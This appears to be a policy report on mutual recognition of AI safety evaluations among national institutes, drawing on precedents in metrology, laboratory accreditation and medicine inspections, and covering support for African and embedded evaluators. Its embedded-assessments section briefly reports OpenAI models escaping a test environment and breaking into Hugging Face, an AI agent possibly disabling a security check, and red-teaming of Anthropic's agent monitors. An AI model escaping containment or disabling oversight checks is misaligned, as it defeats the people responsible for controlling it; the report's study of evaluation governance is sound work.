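A shared standard can also favour older methods. Scientists who studied bisphenol A, an ingredient in some plastics, complained that regulators gave more weight to industry studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice than to academic studies that used more sensitive methods. Careful records can confirm that a laboratory did what it reported, but not that it chose the best test.

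### Measurement institutes and accreditors

Most countries have a national measurement institute that keeps the most accurate standards for units such as the kilogram and the volt. A company that exports precision instruments needs foreign customers to trust its country's standards. If each pair of institutes had signed a separate agreement, 38 institutes would have needed 703 agreements.

On 14 October 1999, the directors of 38 institutes and two international organisations signed a single arrangement, known as the CIPM MRA after the French name of the committee that drew it up. The committee works under the Metre Convention, a treaty of 1875, but the arrangement is a technical agreement between institutes and puts no legal duty on governments.

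Institutes prove their competence through comparisons, which work much like proficiency tests. A pilot institute might send a metal weight to a dozen others in turn. Each reports the mass and its uncertainty without seeing the other results. If one result looks odd, the pilot institute can ask the institute that reported it to check its arithmetic, but does not reveal whether the figure was too high or too low. This prevents an institute from adjusting its answer to match the rest.

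An institute also has to state what it can measure and how precisely. It might claim to calibrate one-kilogram weights to within 30 micrograms. Experts from other institutes review the claim, and the institute must run a quality system that covers the work. If a comparison later contradicts the claim, the institute has to correct the problem, accept a larger uncertainty or withdraw the claim.

The approved claims and comparison results go into a free public database, described in *The CIPM MRA database (KCDB)* by BIPM, the international measurement bureau. A customer can therefore check an institute's record on a particular measurement without having to trust the institute as a whole.

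The arrangement took effect in January 2005, and by January 2021 it covered institutes from 102 countries and economies, according to *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a page from AIST, the Japanese research organisation that includes the national measurement institute. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016) counted almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 approved claims. The committee called its own arrangement a great success "by any measure", but admitted that the comparisons, reviews and database required significant resources.

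National measurement institutes calibrate equipment for other laboratories, which do most of the testing of products such as food, toys and building materials. A parallel recognition arrangement covers the accreditors that check those laboratories. The accreditors began meeting in 1977 as the International Laboratory Accreditation Conference (ILAC), later renamed a "Cooperation", and 36 of them signed the arrangement in November 2000. More than 100 have since joined.

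Suppose a Kenyan laboratory tests coffee for pesticides and a German importer wants to rely on the result. The importer doesn't know the laboratory, but can check whether an accreditor in the ILAC arrangement has approved the laboratory for that test. Approval requires the accreditor to assess the laboratory against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. Teams of foreign accreditors evaluate the accreditor about every four years, and a poor evaluation can lead to its suspension.

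ILAC's arrangement does not oblige governments to accept a laboratory's reports. Correia de Brito and colleagues think the arrangement's reliance on international standards makes it attractive to regulators, but each regulator can still decide against it. A 2008 EU law goes further and requires national authorities to accept certificates from other members' accreditors if those accreditors have passed peer evaluation. Accreditors had spent decades building the system before the EU made recognition compulsory.

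### Inspections of medicine factories

American and European regulators inspect factories to check that medicines are clean, correctly mixed and properly labelled. They often inspected the same factories, sometimes in the same year. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to recognise each other's inspections, but they took 19 years to begin doing so.

| Year | Progress |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The two sides sign a binding agreement with a three-year transition |
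| 2003 | Recognition of medicine inspections has still not begun |
| 2012 | Congress authorises recognition and wider sharing of trade secrets |
| 2014 | American officials begin to observe European audits |
| 2017 | Recognition begins with eight EU countries |
| 2019 | The United States approves the last of the 28 countries for human medicines |
| 2026 | It completes the same work for veterinary medicines |

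The 1998 agreement covered six areas, and most of it failed. Correia de Brito and colleagues explain that trade officials and business leaders had pushed for it, but some of the regulators who had to carry it out were unwilling. In electrical safety, for example, the EU expected the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, to rely on European authorities' checks of their own laboratories. OSHA insisted on visiting the laboratories itself and rejected applications that were incomplete or not in English. By 2016, only the parts on telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) were still working, and they covered about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had expected.

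For medicines, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to judge whether each European country's system was equivalent to its own. The FDA wanted to study national laws and practices and to hold joint training and inspections. An FDA official said the agency had refused to compromise its health mission for trade, and complained that it lacked the money for the assessments. The two sides never finished the planned confidence-building work. The task was feasible, though, since Canada evaluated the 15 countries then in the EU within a shorter transition period.

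One obstacle was that inspection reports contain manufacturers' trade secrets, so the FDA could not freely send the reports abroad without the manufacturers' consent. In 2012 Congress allowed it to share certain inspection information with foreign governments that had shown they could protect it. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report from the US government's auditors, notes that a 2012 law also authorised the FDA to sign recognition agreements with capable foreign regulators.

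The regulators had also cooperated for seven years before the new agreement, conducting joint inspections and meeting regularly about inspection plans, according to the trade publication PharmTech. This helped, but the FDA still needed evidence about every country. In September 2014 the EU invited American officials to observe the audits that European regulators already carried out on each other.

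According to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023), American officials watched European auditors assess a national regulator against 78 indicators, including on factory visits. The FDA then separately assessed the regulator's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, training records and sample inspection reports. A regulator could pass without following exactly the same procedures as the FDA.

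The new terms, agreed in 2017, allowed recognition to start once the FDA had approved eight countries, so the slowest ones could not hold up the rest. Germany did not join until June 2019, and Slovakia was the last to join, on 11 July. The EU had less to do because it had only one American agency to assess.

The two sides share findings but do not have to act on them in the same way. If European inspectors find dirty equipment, the FDA can use that finding and still choose its own penalty. Either side can do its own inspections at any time. The arrangement excludes blood and human tissue, and regulators have yet to decide whether to add vaccines, according to the European Medicines Agency's guide *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

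The early results were useful but modest. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reported that by December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in Europe after reading its partners' reports. The FDA carried out about 1,700 drug inspections in the 2019 financial year, so deferrals in the first two years came to only about 5% of its normal workload. However, it did not finish approving the European countries until near the end of that period. Abdoo, an FDA official, also cited a review by the US National Academies that found surprisingly little data on whether such agreements work.

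The arrangement became more valuable when the pandemic stopped most travel in March 2020. The FDA began to accept European inspections of factories in other parts of the world, such as India and China. European regulators have been able to rely on American inspections outside the United States only since October 2025.

Sharing is still harder in larger groups. RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort* describes a programme through which regulators share inspections of factories that make active pharmaceutical ingredients. Regulators readily shared their inspection plans but made only moderate progress on sharing reports, and the number of joint inspections fell by half from one reporting period to the next.

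### Conditions, time and law

The arrangements took between about five years and more than two decades to build.

| Arrangement | What members accept | Legally binding? | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Certificates | No | 5 years from joint drafting to first recognition |
| OECD chemicals system | Test data | Yes | 3 years from the start of joint work in 1978 to the decision on data; 8 more to the inspection rules |
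| CIPM MRA | Calibration certificates | No | Over 5 years from signature to full effect, after a century of work on common units |
| ILAC | Reports from accredited laboratories | No, but EU law requires acceptance within the EU | 23 years from first meeting to signature |
| US–EU medicine inspections | Inspection findings | Yes | 19 years from signature to first use; 21 to cover every EU country |

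Countries usually needed a detailed common standard before they could agree on mutual recognition. The United States and the EU found it relatively easy to agree on marine equipment in 2004, because both already followed rules from the International Maritime Organization. They now accept each other's approvals for 49 types of equipment. The Common Criteria countries also had a common standard, but it left laboratories so much freedom that members had to write more specific ones.

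Members also needed direct evidence of each other's competence. The measurement institutes got it by comparing results, and the FDA got it by watching auditors at work. This evidence has to stay current, because staff leave and budgets shrink. GAO found that the FDA had lost many experienced inspectors and carried out 36% fewer drug inspections in 2023 than in 2019, so the FDA and European regulators have equal reason to keep checking each other.

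The people carrying out mutual recognition also had to want it. In 1998 the FDA saw it mainly as a favour to trade negotiators. By the 2010s more medicine factories were in Asia, and the time the FDA saved on inspections in Europe allowed more inspections elsewhere. In 2004 the European Commission similarly concluded from the 1998 agreement that political agreements could not guarantee results when independent agencies had to implement them.

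These conditions are hardest to meet where recognition would save the most. Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that countries can easily recognise each other's tests of lightly regulated products, but regulators often accept the manufacturer's own declaration for these instead of requiring an outside test. Repeated testing costs far more for medicines and other heavily regulated goods, but regulators are also more reluctant to trust foreign testing of them.

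Binding law matters less than it might appear from the table. The measurement institutes built a worldwide system without it, while the binding US–EU agreement on medicines achieved almost nothing for 19 years. Law probably helped more with chemicals, because a cautious regulator always has a reason to ask for one more test, and the Council's decision removed that option. It is hard to tell how much the law helped, because the OECD estimated savings against a world that lacks common methods and laboratory inspections as well as a duty to accept data.

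A 2012 American law probably did more than any other for mutual recognition of medicine inspections by allowing the FDA to share its inspection reports. It did not require anyone to accept foreign reports.

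## Mutual recognition of AI evaluations

The Network's members do not seem to have agreed to recognise each other's AI evaluations. In the 2024 Seoul statement that led to the Network, the signatories promised only "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes and set no specific goals, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) points out. Several organisations have since proposed going further.

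### Who would accept what

The broadest proposal is in *Safer together*, an article published on the OECD's AI website shortly before the Network's first meeting in November 2024. Under it, a model tested by one member would gain credibility with all the others. Developers would avoid repeated tests and paperwork, and institutes would save money. The article also warns that relying on a partner for critical safety work could be damaging if a diplomatic dispute ended the cooperation.

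*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers only the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. The two would recognise each other's results, agree on who tests which systems, and measure risks in the same way, but each could decide how much risk to accept. Tests that need secret information would stay separate. British work on chemical and biological dangers could help the AI Office and help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. By March 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models and the AI Office none, so at first nearly all the shared results would have come from the British institute.

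In September 2026, the industry group techUK called for Britain and the EU to negotiate mutual recognition agreements and create an "AI assurance partnership" between the same two bodies, according to MLex's *Separate UK, EU tech sovereignty pushes risk fragmentation, lobby group says* (2026). The existing trade agreement between Britain and the EU is unlikely to make them do so because, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes, it explicitly recognises each side's "right to regulate".

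Developers also support mutual recognition. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls on national institutes to share methods and "recognize trusted evidence". OpenAI would benefit from facing fewer tests, so its support is weak evidence that recognition would make models safer.

Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, proposes a much narrower agreement, in which regulators and institutes would settle only what an evaluation report must contain, such as the exact model version, the evaluator's access, the elicitation methods, the statistics and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then read a European report and decide whether another test was needed. Without common requirements, a developer might have to prepare five versions of the same report.

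The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which had many Chinese contributors, also recommends a gradual approach, starting with joint evaluations and exchanges of methods before exploring recognition of results. It assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements in a category that combines recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement.

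Most of the promised savings for developers are still in the future, because few countries require AI models to be tested, whereas drug companies must satisfy inspectors before they can sell a medicine. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries without a leading developer, and finds almost no binding testing requirements outside the EU. Until more governments make testing compulsory, recognition would mainly save institutes money and spare developers' engineers some work in the busy weeks before a release.

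Countries also gain from foreign tests without recognising them. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them before release. People in other countries used the same model, so the fixes protected them too.

### A ladder of commitments

"Recognition" can mean anything from borrowing a test to accepting another government's decision. The table ranks the possibilities, with the least demanding at the bottom.

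| Rung | What one institute accepts from another | Position in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A judgement that a model is safe enough to release | Does not exist | Similar risk limits, legal authority, and agreement on who answers for mistakes |
| 3 | Findings, such as "this model can take over a company network" | Informal reliance only | Proof of the other institute's competence, shared definitions, and a way to suspend recognition |
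| 2 | Raw results, meaning scores and logs | Joint exercises and some work between pairs of institutes | Complete records, a common format, and the developer's permission |
| 1 | Test materials, such as questions and software | Common | Licences, clear instructions, and secure handling of dangerous questions |

At the lowest level of recognition, an institute uses another's test but runs it itself, as many evaluators do with Britain's Inspect software. At the second level, it does its own analysis of another institute's run, which saves the cost of running the model. It needs the logs as well as the scores because it may want to regrade the answers.

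Recognition of other institutes' AI evaluations is only informal. CEPA reports that governments, companies and researchers depend on the British institute's evaluations of more than 30 advanced models, but any of them can ignore a British report without giving a reason. Under formal recognition, an institute would treat a partner's finding as its own unless it had a specific reason to doubt it.

Members could recognise each other's findings of danger more easily than their reassuring findings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. If British testers saw a model take over a simulated network, Canada's institute could confirm this from the logs. If the model failed, the Canadians would have to trust that the British had tried hard enough to draw out the capability. Members could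 therefore begin by recognising only findings of danger, and use reassuring ones to decide which models to test last.

The highest level of recognition, in which members accept each other's judgements on whether a model may be released, is largely hypothetical because hardly any member makes such judgements. Even the EU AI Office, which can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, does not license models in advance. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make American government tests compulsory for the most capable models but leave the release decision to the developer.

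*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a system that could support the fourth rung. National regulators would authorise releases based on independent tests, and an international agency would certify each country's system. Uncertified countries could not import advanced AI chips. A voluntary network cannot impose that penalty, so it probably cannot go beyond the third rung.

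### Five obstacles

Developers keep changing models and their safeguards after a test, so a finding should apply to an exact version with stated safeguards and lapse after a major change. Recording findings about abilities and safeguards separately would help, because a new filter can change what users can obtain from a model without changing what the model can do. OpenAI's blueprint proposes thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation, but a threshold can miss important changes. The British institute's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete an industrial cyber range soon went out of date when a newer version of the model completed it.

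Results also depend on elicitation. The receiving institute can set a minimum, such as ten attempts with 100 million tokens each, and decline to recognise tests that fall below it. But this minimum doesn't ensure that the evaluators' prompts were good, so it would be sensible for the receiving institute to repeat a few tasks with its own prompts before relying on the other results.

Governments disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and even about which models need attention. Schwab and colleagues give the example of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed the EU's threshold but not Korea's.

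The best way to handle differing risk thresholds is for countries to recognise each other's measurements but decide for themselves what to do about them, as they do under the OECD's chemicals system. If a model completes a cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts, a government that tolerates a 20% success rate would act and one that tolerates 50% would not, but both could use the same test. This does not help if a country's threshold means that nobody there tests the model.

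Secret tests are harder to recognise because a foreign institute cannot inspect them. The United States has had a classified process for testing models since June 2026, according to CEPA. Security-cleared experts from a close ally could examine a test and vouch for it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes could still align the less sensitive parts. Neither solution would give Kenya or France much reason to trust a secret finding that a model was safe. A secret warning is more useful, since either country could respond by testing the model itself.

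Mutual recognition is particularly difficult for the EU AI Office because it investigates possible breaches of the law and has to follow a legal procedure. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites draft rules from March 2026 on how the European Commission should conduct such proceedings. The office could not penalise a company simply because the UK considered its model dangerous, but it could treat a British report as evidence, hear the developer's reply and reach its own decision. The AI Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but those experts cannot decide the case.

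Developers might stop volunteering models to the British institute if it passed every bad result to the AI Office. If developers could decide whether to submit the report, the AI Office would mostly see good results. It would be better for the two bodies to agree before testing which kinds of finding the institute would pass on, and to limit these to serious dangers.

The EU does not intend to depend entirely on others. Breached.Company (2026) reports that a Commission plan from July includes building the EU's own capacity to test advanced models before they reach the market. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that governments increasingly run their own evaluations and often specialise in risks that match their national priorities. Specialisation could eventually make recognition more attractive, because no institute would have its own tests for every risk.

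### One agreement or forty-five

If every pair of the Network's ten members signed a separate agreement, they would need 45 agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2). A single multilateral agreement would replace all of them. An eleventh member could then sign that agreement instead of negotiating ten bilateral ones.

The difference is even larger for checking competence. The Network would need 90 assessments if each member assessed the other nine, but only ten if a shared team assessed each institute once. This matters most to small institutes, which could not spare the staff for nine assessments.

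One advantage of separate agreements is that they can vary. Britain and Canada could recognise each other's findings on sensitive cyber tests while accepting only raw results from other partners. Ten governments negotiating one text would probably settle for what the most cautious could accept. A reasonable compromise is one agreement with optional parts, in which each member lists the kinds of test it will recognise and the level of recognition it has reached for each. Members that were ready could start without waiting for the rest, as the United States and eight EU countries did with medicine inspections.

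A common agreement would also give weaker members more say. Schwab and colleagues warn that in bilateral arrangements the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda and methods. Canada and Kenya would probably accept many results and supply few, since Adan and colleagues found no record of either country running models in the joint exercises.

### The value of a second test

Recognition saves money but loses the protection that repeated tests give. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each institute has a 20% chance of missing it. If three institutes test the model independently, the chance that all of them miss the danger is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If only one tests it and the other two recognise the result, the chance is 20%.

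Institutes that share methods are not fully independent, however. Suppose there is a probability *s* that their common method cannot detect the danger at all. Otherwise, each institute misses it independently with probability *q*. The chance that *n* institutes all miss the danger is then:

**s + (1 − s) × qⁿ**

To make the comparison fair, *q* is set at (0.2 − *s*)/(1 − *s*), which keeps each institute's overall chance of a miss at 20%.

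| Chance of a shared blind spot (*s*) | One test misses | Two tests both miss | Three tests all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If there is a 10% chance that the tests share a blind spot, a second test cuts the risk almost in half, but a third reduces it by only one more percentage point. If the chance is 20%, the blind spot accounts for every miss, so repeating the test doesn't reduce the risk.

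Whether another test is worth its cost depends on how much damage a missed danger would cause. Suppose one model in twenty has a hidden danger, missing it causes £1 billion of damage, and each test costs £1 million. If the tests are independent, the second prevents an average of £8 million of damage per model and the third £1.6 million, so both are worth running. If there is a 10% chance that the tests share a blind spot, the second prevents about £4.4 million, but the third only about £0.5 million, half its cost. If a missed danger would cause only £100 million of damage, even a second independent test would cost more than the damage it prevents.

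When institutes use the same methods, they can recognise each other's results more easily, but they learn less from repeating each other's tests. Christoph's proposal avoids much of this problem by standardising reports and letting evaluators choose their methods. For the most serious risks, members could recognise one institute's result and also pay for a second test that uses different tasks and software. For minor risks, one test would usually be enough.

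More tests also produce more false alarms. If each institute has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a danger, the chance that at least one of three independent institutes does so is about 14%. Members would therefore need to check a warning before asking a developer to delay a release, perhaps by reading the logs together.

### Choosing a lenient evaluator

If all members accepted one another's results, a developer could take its model to the institute most likely to approve it. Faveri and colleagues call this "regulatory venue shopping" and see preventing it as one purpose of making countries' rules more consistent.

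A developer could exploit mutual recognition even if all the institutes were equally strict. Suppose again that each has a 20% chance of missing a danger. A developer privately asks three of them to test a dangerous model and publishes only the most favourable report. The chance that at least one institute misses the danger is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Three tests therefore protect less well than one when the developer can choose which result to publish, although they protect much better than one when a warning from any institute counts. Shared methods reduce the developer's advantage somewhat, because the institutes disagree less often. With a 10% chance of a shared blind spot, the chance of getting a favourable report falls to about 37%.

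Developers currently have little reason to look for the most lenient institute. Most institutes can't approve or block anything, and a favourable report from an institute with a weak reputation would impress few customers. This would change if a report became a condition of sale. Under OpenAI's blueprint, for example, American federal agencies would be banned from using advanced AI systems without "a recognized safety evaluation". A government that wanted to attract AI companies might then be tempted to run an easy test, and an institute that depended on developers for access might worry about seeming too strict.

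The Network could reduce the danger in several ways:

- **Assign the evaluator.** Thurnherr and colleagues propose clear policies on who evaluates which systems. Members could divide the work by type of risk or take turns, so that the developer did not choose.
- **Register tests in advance.** Institutes would tell each other when a test began and share its main result, however it turned out. A developer could then no longer hide two warnings behind one favourable report.
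- **Retest a random sample.** A second institute could repeat part of one evaluation in ten. An institute that often missed dangers others found would have to explain why.
- **Require a second opinion on national champions.** If an institute cleared a developer from its own country, other members would recognise the result only after a foreign institute had checked it.
- **Keep the right to refuse.** Any member could reject a result if it gave its reasons to the others, and members could suspend recognition of an institute whose work was repeatedly poor.

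Registration is the easiest to introduce because it costs little and requires no new powers. Developers would still need to agree to let institutes tell each other about a test. Assignment is harder under voluntary access, because a developer can refuse to work with the institute it is assigned. The Network could not overrule the refusal, but its members could decline to recognise results from any institute the developer chose instead.

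## Support for weaker institutes and independent evaluators

Mutual recognition would leave most testing to the few institutes that already do it well. A coordinator can help the others catch up by offering support, the obvious remedy for partners that are willing but unable. Support is also the coordinator's main source of influence, because it can come with conditions.

### Six forms of support

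The table shows who provides each kind of support now and how secure it is.

| Support | Main suppliers | Usual terms | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test software | British and Singaporean institutes | Free to download and adapt | Not from anyone who has a copy, but updates could stop |
| Computing power | Cloud companies | Credits for one project or a fixed period | Yes |
| Access to models | Developers | Voluntary agreements, or research credits for public models | Yes, except for open models already downloaded |
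| Staff exchanges | Pairs of governments, such as Britain and Canada | Agreed case by case | Yes |
| Training | Institutes, through workshops and joint exercises | Usually free | Only future sessions |
| Grants | Governments and foundations | Fixed purpose and period | Rarely during the grant, but renewal is uncertain |

Software costs less to share than other kinds of support and is harder to take back, but it is of limited use to an institute that has nowhere to run it. In the third joint exercise, Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks on its own platform, and Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the tasks or reuse the tools.

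Studies and evaluations vary widely in how much computing power they need. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 processor-hours for a study of speech recognition. In the British test of Claude Mythos Preview, the model made ten attempts at a cyber range with 100 million tokens each, which can add up to a billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, testing one model on one such range would cost $5,000. An institute that tested ten models a year on twenty such ranges would spend $1 million a year.

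Companies usually provide computing power as credits that expire. Amazon's research credits, for example, run in 12-month cycles, and researchers have to compete for them again each cycle. Adan and colleagues found that none of the programmes used by African evaluators renewed automatically, and that the commercial ones did not disclose their rules on publishing results.

Staff exchanges can teach skills that a written guide cannot, such as noticing that a model failed because of a broken tool. But a small institute that sends an engineer loses them for several months, and perhaps permanently if a richer employer makes an offer. A grant to pay for a temporary replacement would help. Exchanges may suit new institutes in wealthy countries better than grants would. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has backed the creation of a national institute, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime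 Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026), and the Netherlands will probably find it easier to get money than experienced testers.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues studied how the terms of support affect the people who receive it. Their framework asks about four things:

- **Power:** Who decides what to test and how to score it, and who controls the computers, data, funding and model access?
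- **Access:** Who can use these resources, for how long and on what conditions?
- **Adequacy:** Is the evaluation rigorous, and does it suit the place where people will use the model?
- **Independence:** Can evaluators choose what to test, publish the results and continue their work without someone else's approval?

The researchers searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 in detail and selected 12 projects. Three of the researchers classified every project independently, then settled disagreements by discussion.

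Four of the twelve lack a full independence rating. Two reviewed existing evaluations or research without running a model, and in the other two, no African author had a role in design or analysis. The table shows the other eight.

| Project | Subject | Control of design | Control of resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's second exercise, Kenya's part | Safety in Kiswahili | External | External | None |
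| Network's third exercise, Kenya's part | AI agents and fraud | Shared | External | Minimal |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six languages | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 kinds of task in 64 languages | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three tests in 17 languages | African | External | Partial |
| InkubaLM | A small model for African languages | African | Shared | Partial |
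| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in two languages | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti | Opinions in tweets in five languages | African | African | High |

Control over a test's design alone never gave evaluators more than partial independence. For example, Masakhane, an African research community, designed the Uhura test and had people translate the questions, but it depended on free credits from OpenAI to test some of the models. Several of Uhura's co-authors also worked for OpenAI. The team published independently, but OpenAI could have ended the credits, and the researchers could see only the models' inputs and outputs.

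This finding is partly circular, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. It also depends on how they classified grants. They count Sunbird as controlling its resources, even though the Hewlett Foundation paid for its processors, because a foundation is unlikely to withdraw a grant halfway through. If they had classified the grant as external, Sunbird would have been either a counterexample or another partly independent project.

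The sample is too small for statistical conclusions. Of the projects that ran models, only three combined African design with wholly external resources, and Masakhane was involved in all three. The study also relied on public documents, which may leave out private agreements. It is therefore better evidence of how dependence can arise than of how common it is.

From these cases, Adan and colleagues draw three propositions about support:

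- **Access without control can reproduce dependence.** Participants in a joint exercise should have direct access to models and lead at least one part of the work.
- **Project funding is poorly suited to independent evaluation.** All twelve projects relied on resources that would run out, whereas an evaluator needs to keep testing as models change. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no publicly documented computing facilities of its own.
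- **Designing the framework together is a matter of governance as well as method.** Whoever decides what counts as harm also decides which dangers the test can miss.

A study of ultrasound scans gives the first proposition some support. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, but researchers in Spain did all the analysis on a single consumer graphics card, so more hardware would not have changed the hospitals' role. The evidence for long-term funding is less direct, because the sample contains no permanently funded project for comparison. The inference is still reasonable, since a grant that ends this year cannot pay to test next year's model.

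### Evaluators inside the companies

The best-known independent evaluators have less trouble raising money. METR, an American non-profit that studies whether advanced AI could act dangerously without human direction, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times the American institute's budget for 2024/25. METR still depends on developers for access to their internal systems.

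In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work with a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The method is useful for studying how companies use AI internally. An evaluator who tests a model through an ordinary online connection cannot tell whether the company would notice one of its own AI agents disabling a security check.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials that showed both the value of such access and its limits. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question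 the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. The table compares the terms of three agreements.

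| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Company's power to redact | Can require removal of certain sensitive findings | Can request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
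| Other publication terms | Company has no veto | Staff conversations need formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent proof | No results on models used only inside the company |
| What evaluators can disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected the findings | How redactions or refused confirmations affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

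*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic has no veto. This is valuable but leaves the company considerable control. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also supplies the METR team's equipment and workspace.

METR soon had to work within the redaction rule. On 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that the public case is incomplete but have to trust METR's judgement about the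 missing evidence.

OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not "employee-like".

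The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious restriction on Transluce. Outsiders can already test released models, but only embedded evaluators can test internal ones, so the public will learn least about those. Transluce will still give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Goodfire differs again because its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this to contract work. He welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but argues that they fall short of the September promise.

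### What an international body could add

The easiest way for a coordinator to help would be to offer a standard access agreement. Each evaluator now negotiates its own terms. The agreement could follow the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues, who want developers to give reasons when they refuse a request, and evaluators to keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Developers would have only a narrow right to remove sensitive information.

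A template would also need to settle how long a company has to fix a problem before publication, a term that *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes. Without a deadline, a reasonable security precaution could delay publication indefinitely.

The template could also name a government institute that would read the unredacted report. The institute's staff could check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion without revealing that evidence to the company's rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic might refuse, especially if the institute were foreign. They might be more willing if the institute could publish only a short statement of whether it agreed with the conclusion.

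Accreditation would help governments decide whose work to trust. The EU's code of practice calls for "adequately qualified" external evaluators, and an Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with several levels and qualifications for particular kinds of work. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees company auditors, with power to revoke accreditation. An international coordinator could run the programme without that legal power, but governments would have to decide whether to require evaluators to have its approval.

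Many contributors to that proposal work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the rules, as strict entry requirements could protect established organisations from competition. Adan and colleagues raise a related concern, that organisations with good facilities have drafted most of the existing standards. An accreditor could reduce this problem by approving evaluators for specific tests. An African group could then qualify to judge safety in Kiswahili without the secure laboratory needed for biological tests.

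Independent funding would help most where an evaluator would otherwise take money from the company it assesses. Transluce has refused payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Smaller evaluators may not be able to afford to refuse payment. A coordinator could collect contributions from governments and developers in a common fund and choose the evaluators itself, so that no developer paid its own evaluator directly. The fund should probably favour newcomers over organisations like METR, which can already attract large donations.

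### The Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) has distributed money in this way since 1991. It began as a pilot programme at the World Bank and became more independent in 1994. Governments contribute in four-year rounds, and the GEF pays for projects on problems such as climate change and the loss of wildlife. Implementing agencies, rather than the GEF itself, run the projects. The first three were the World Bank and the UN's development and environment programmes, and the group later grew to 18, including conservation charities and regional development banks.

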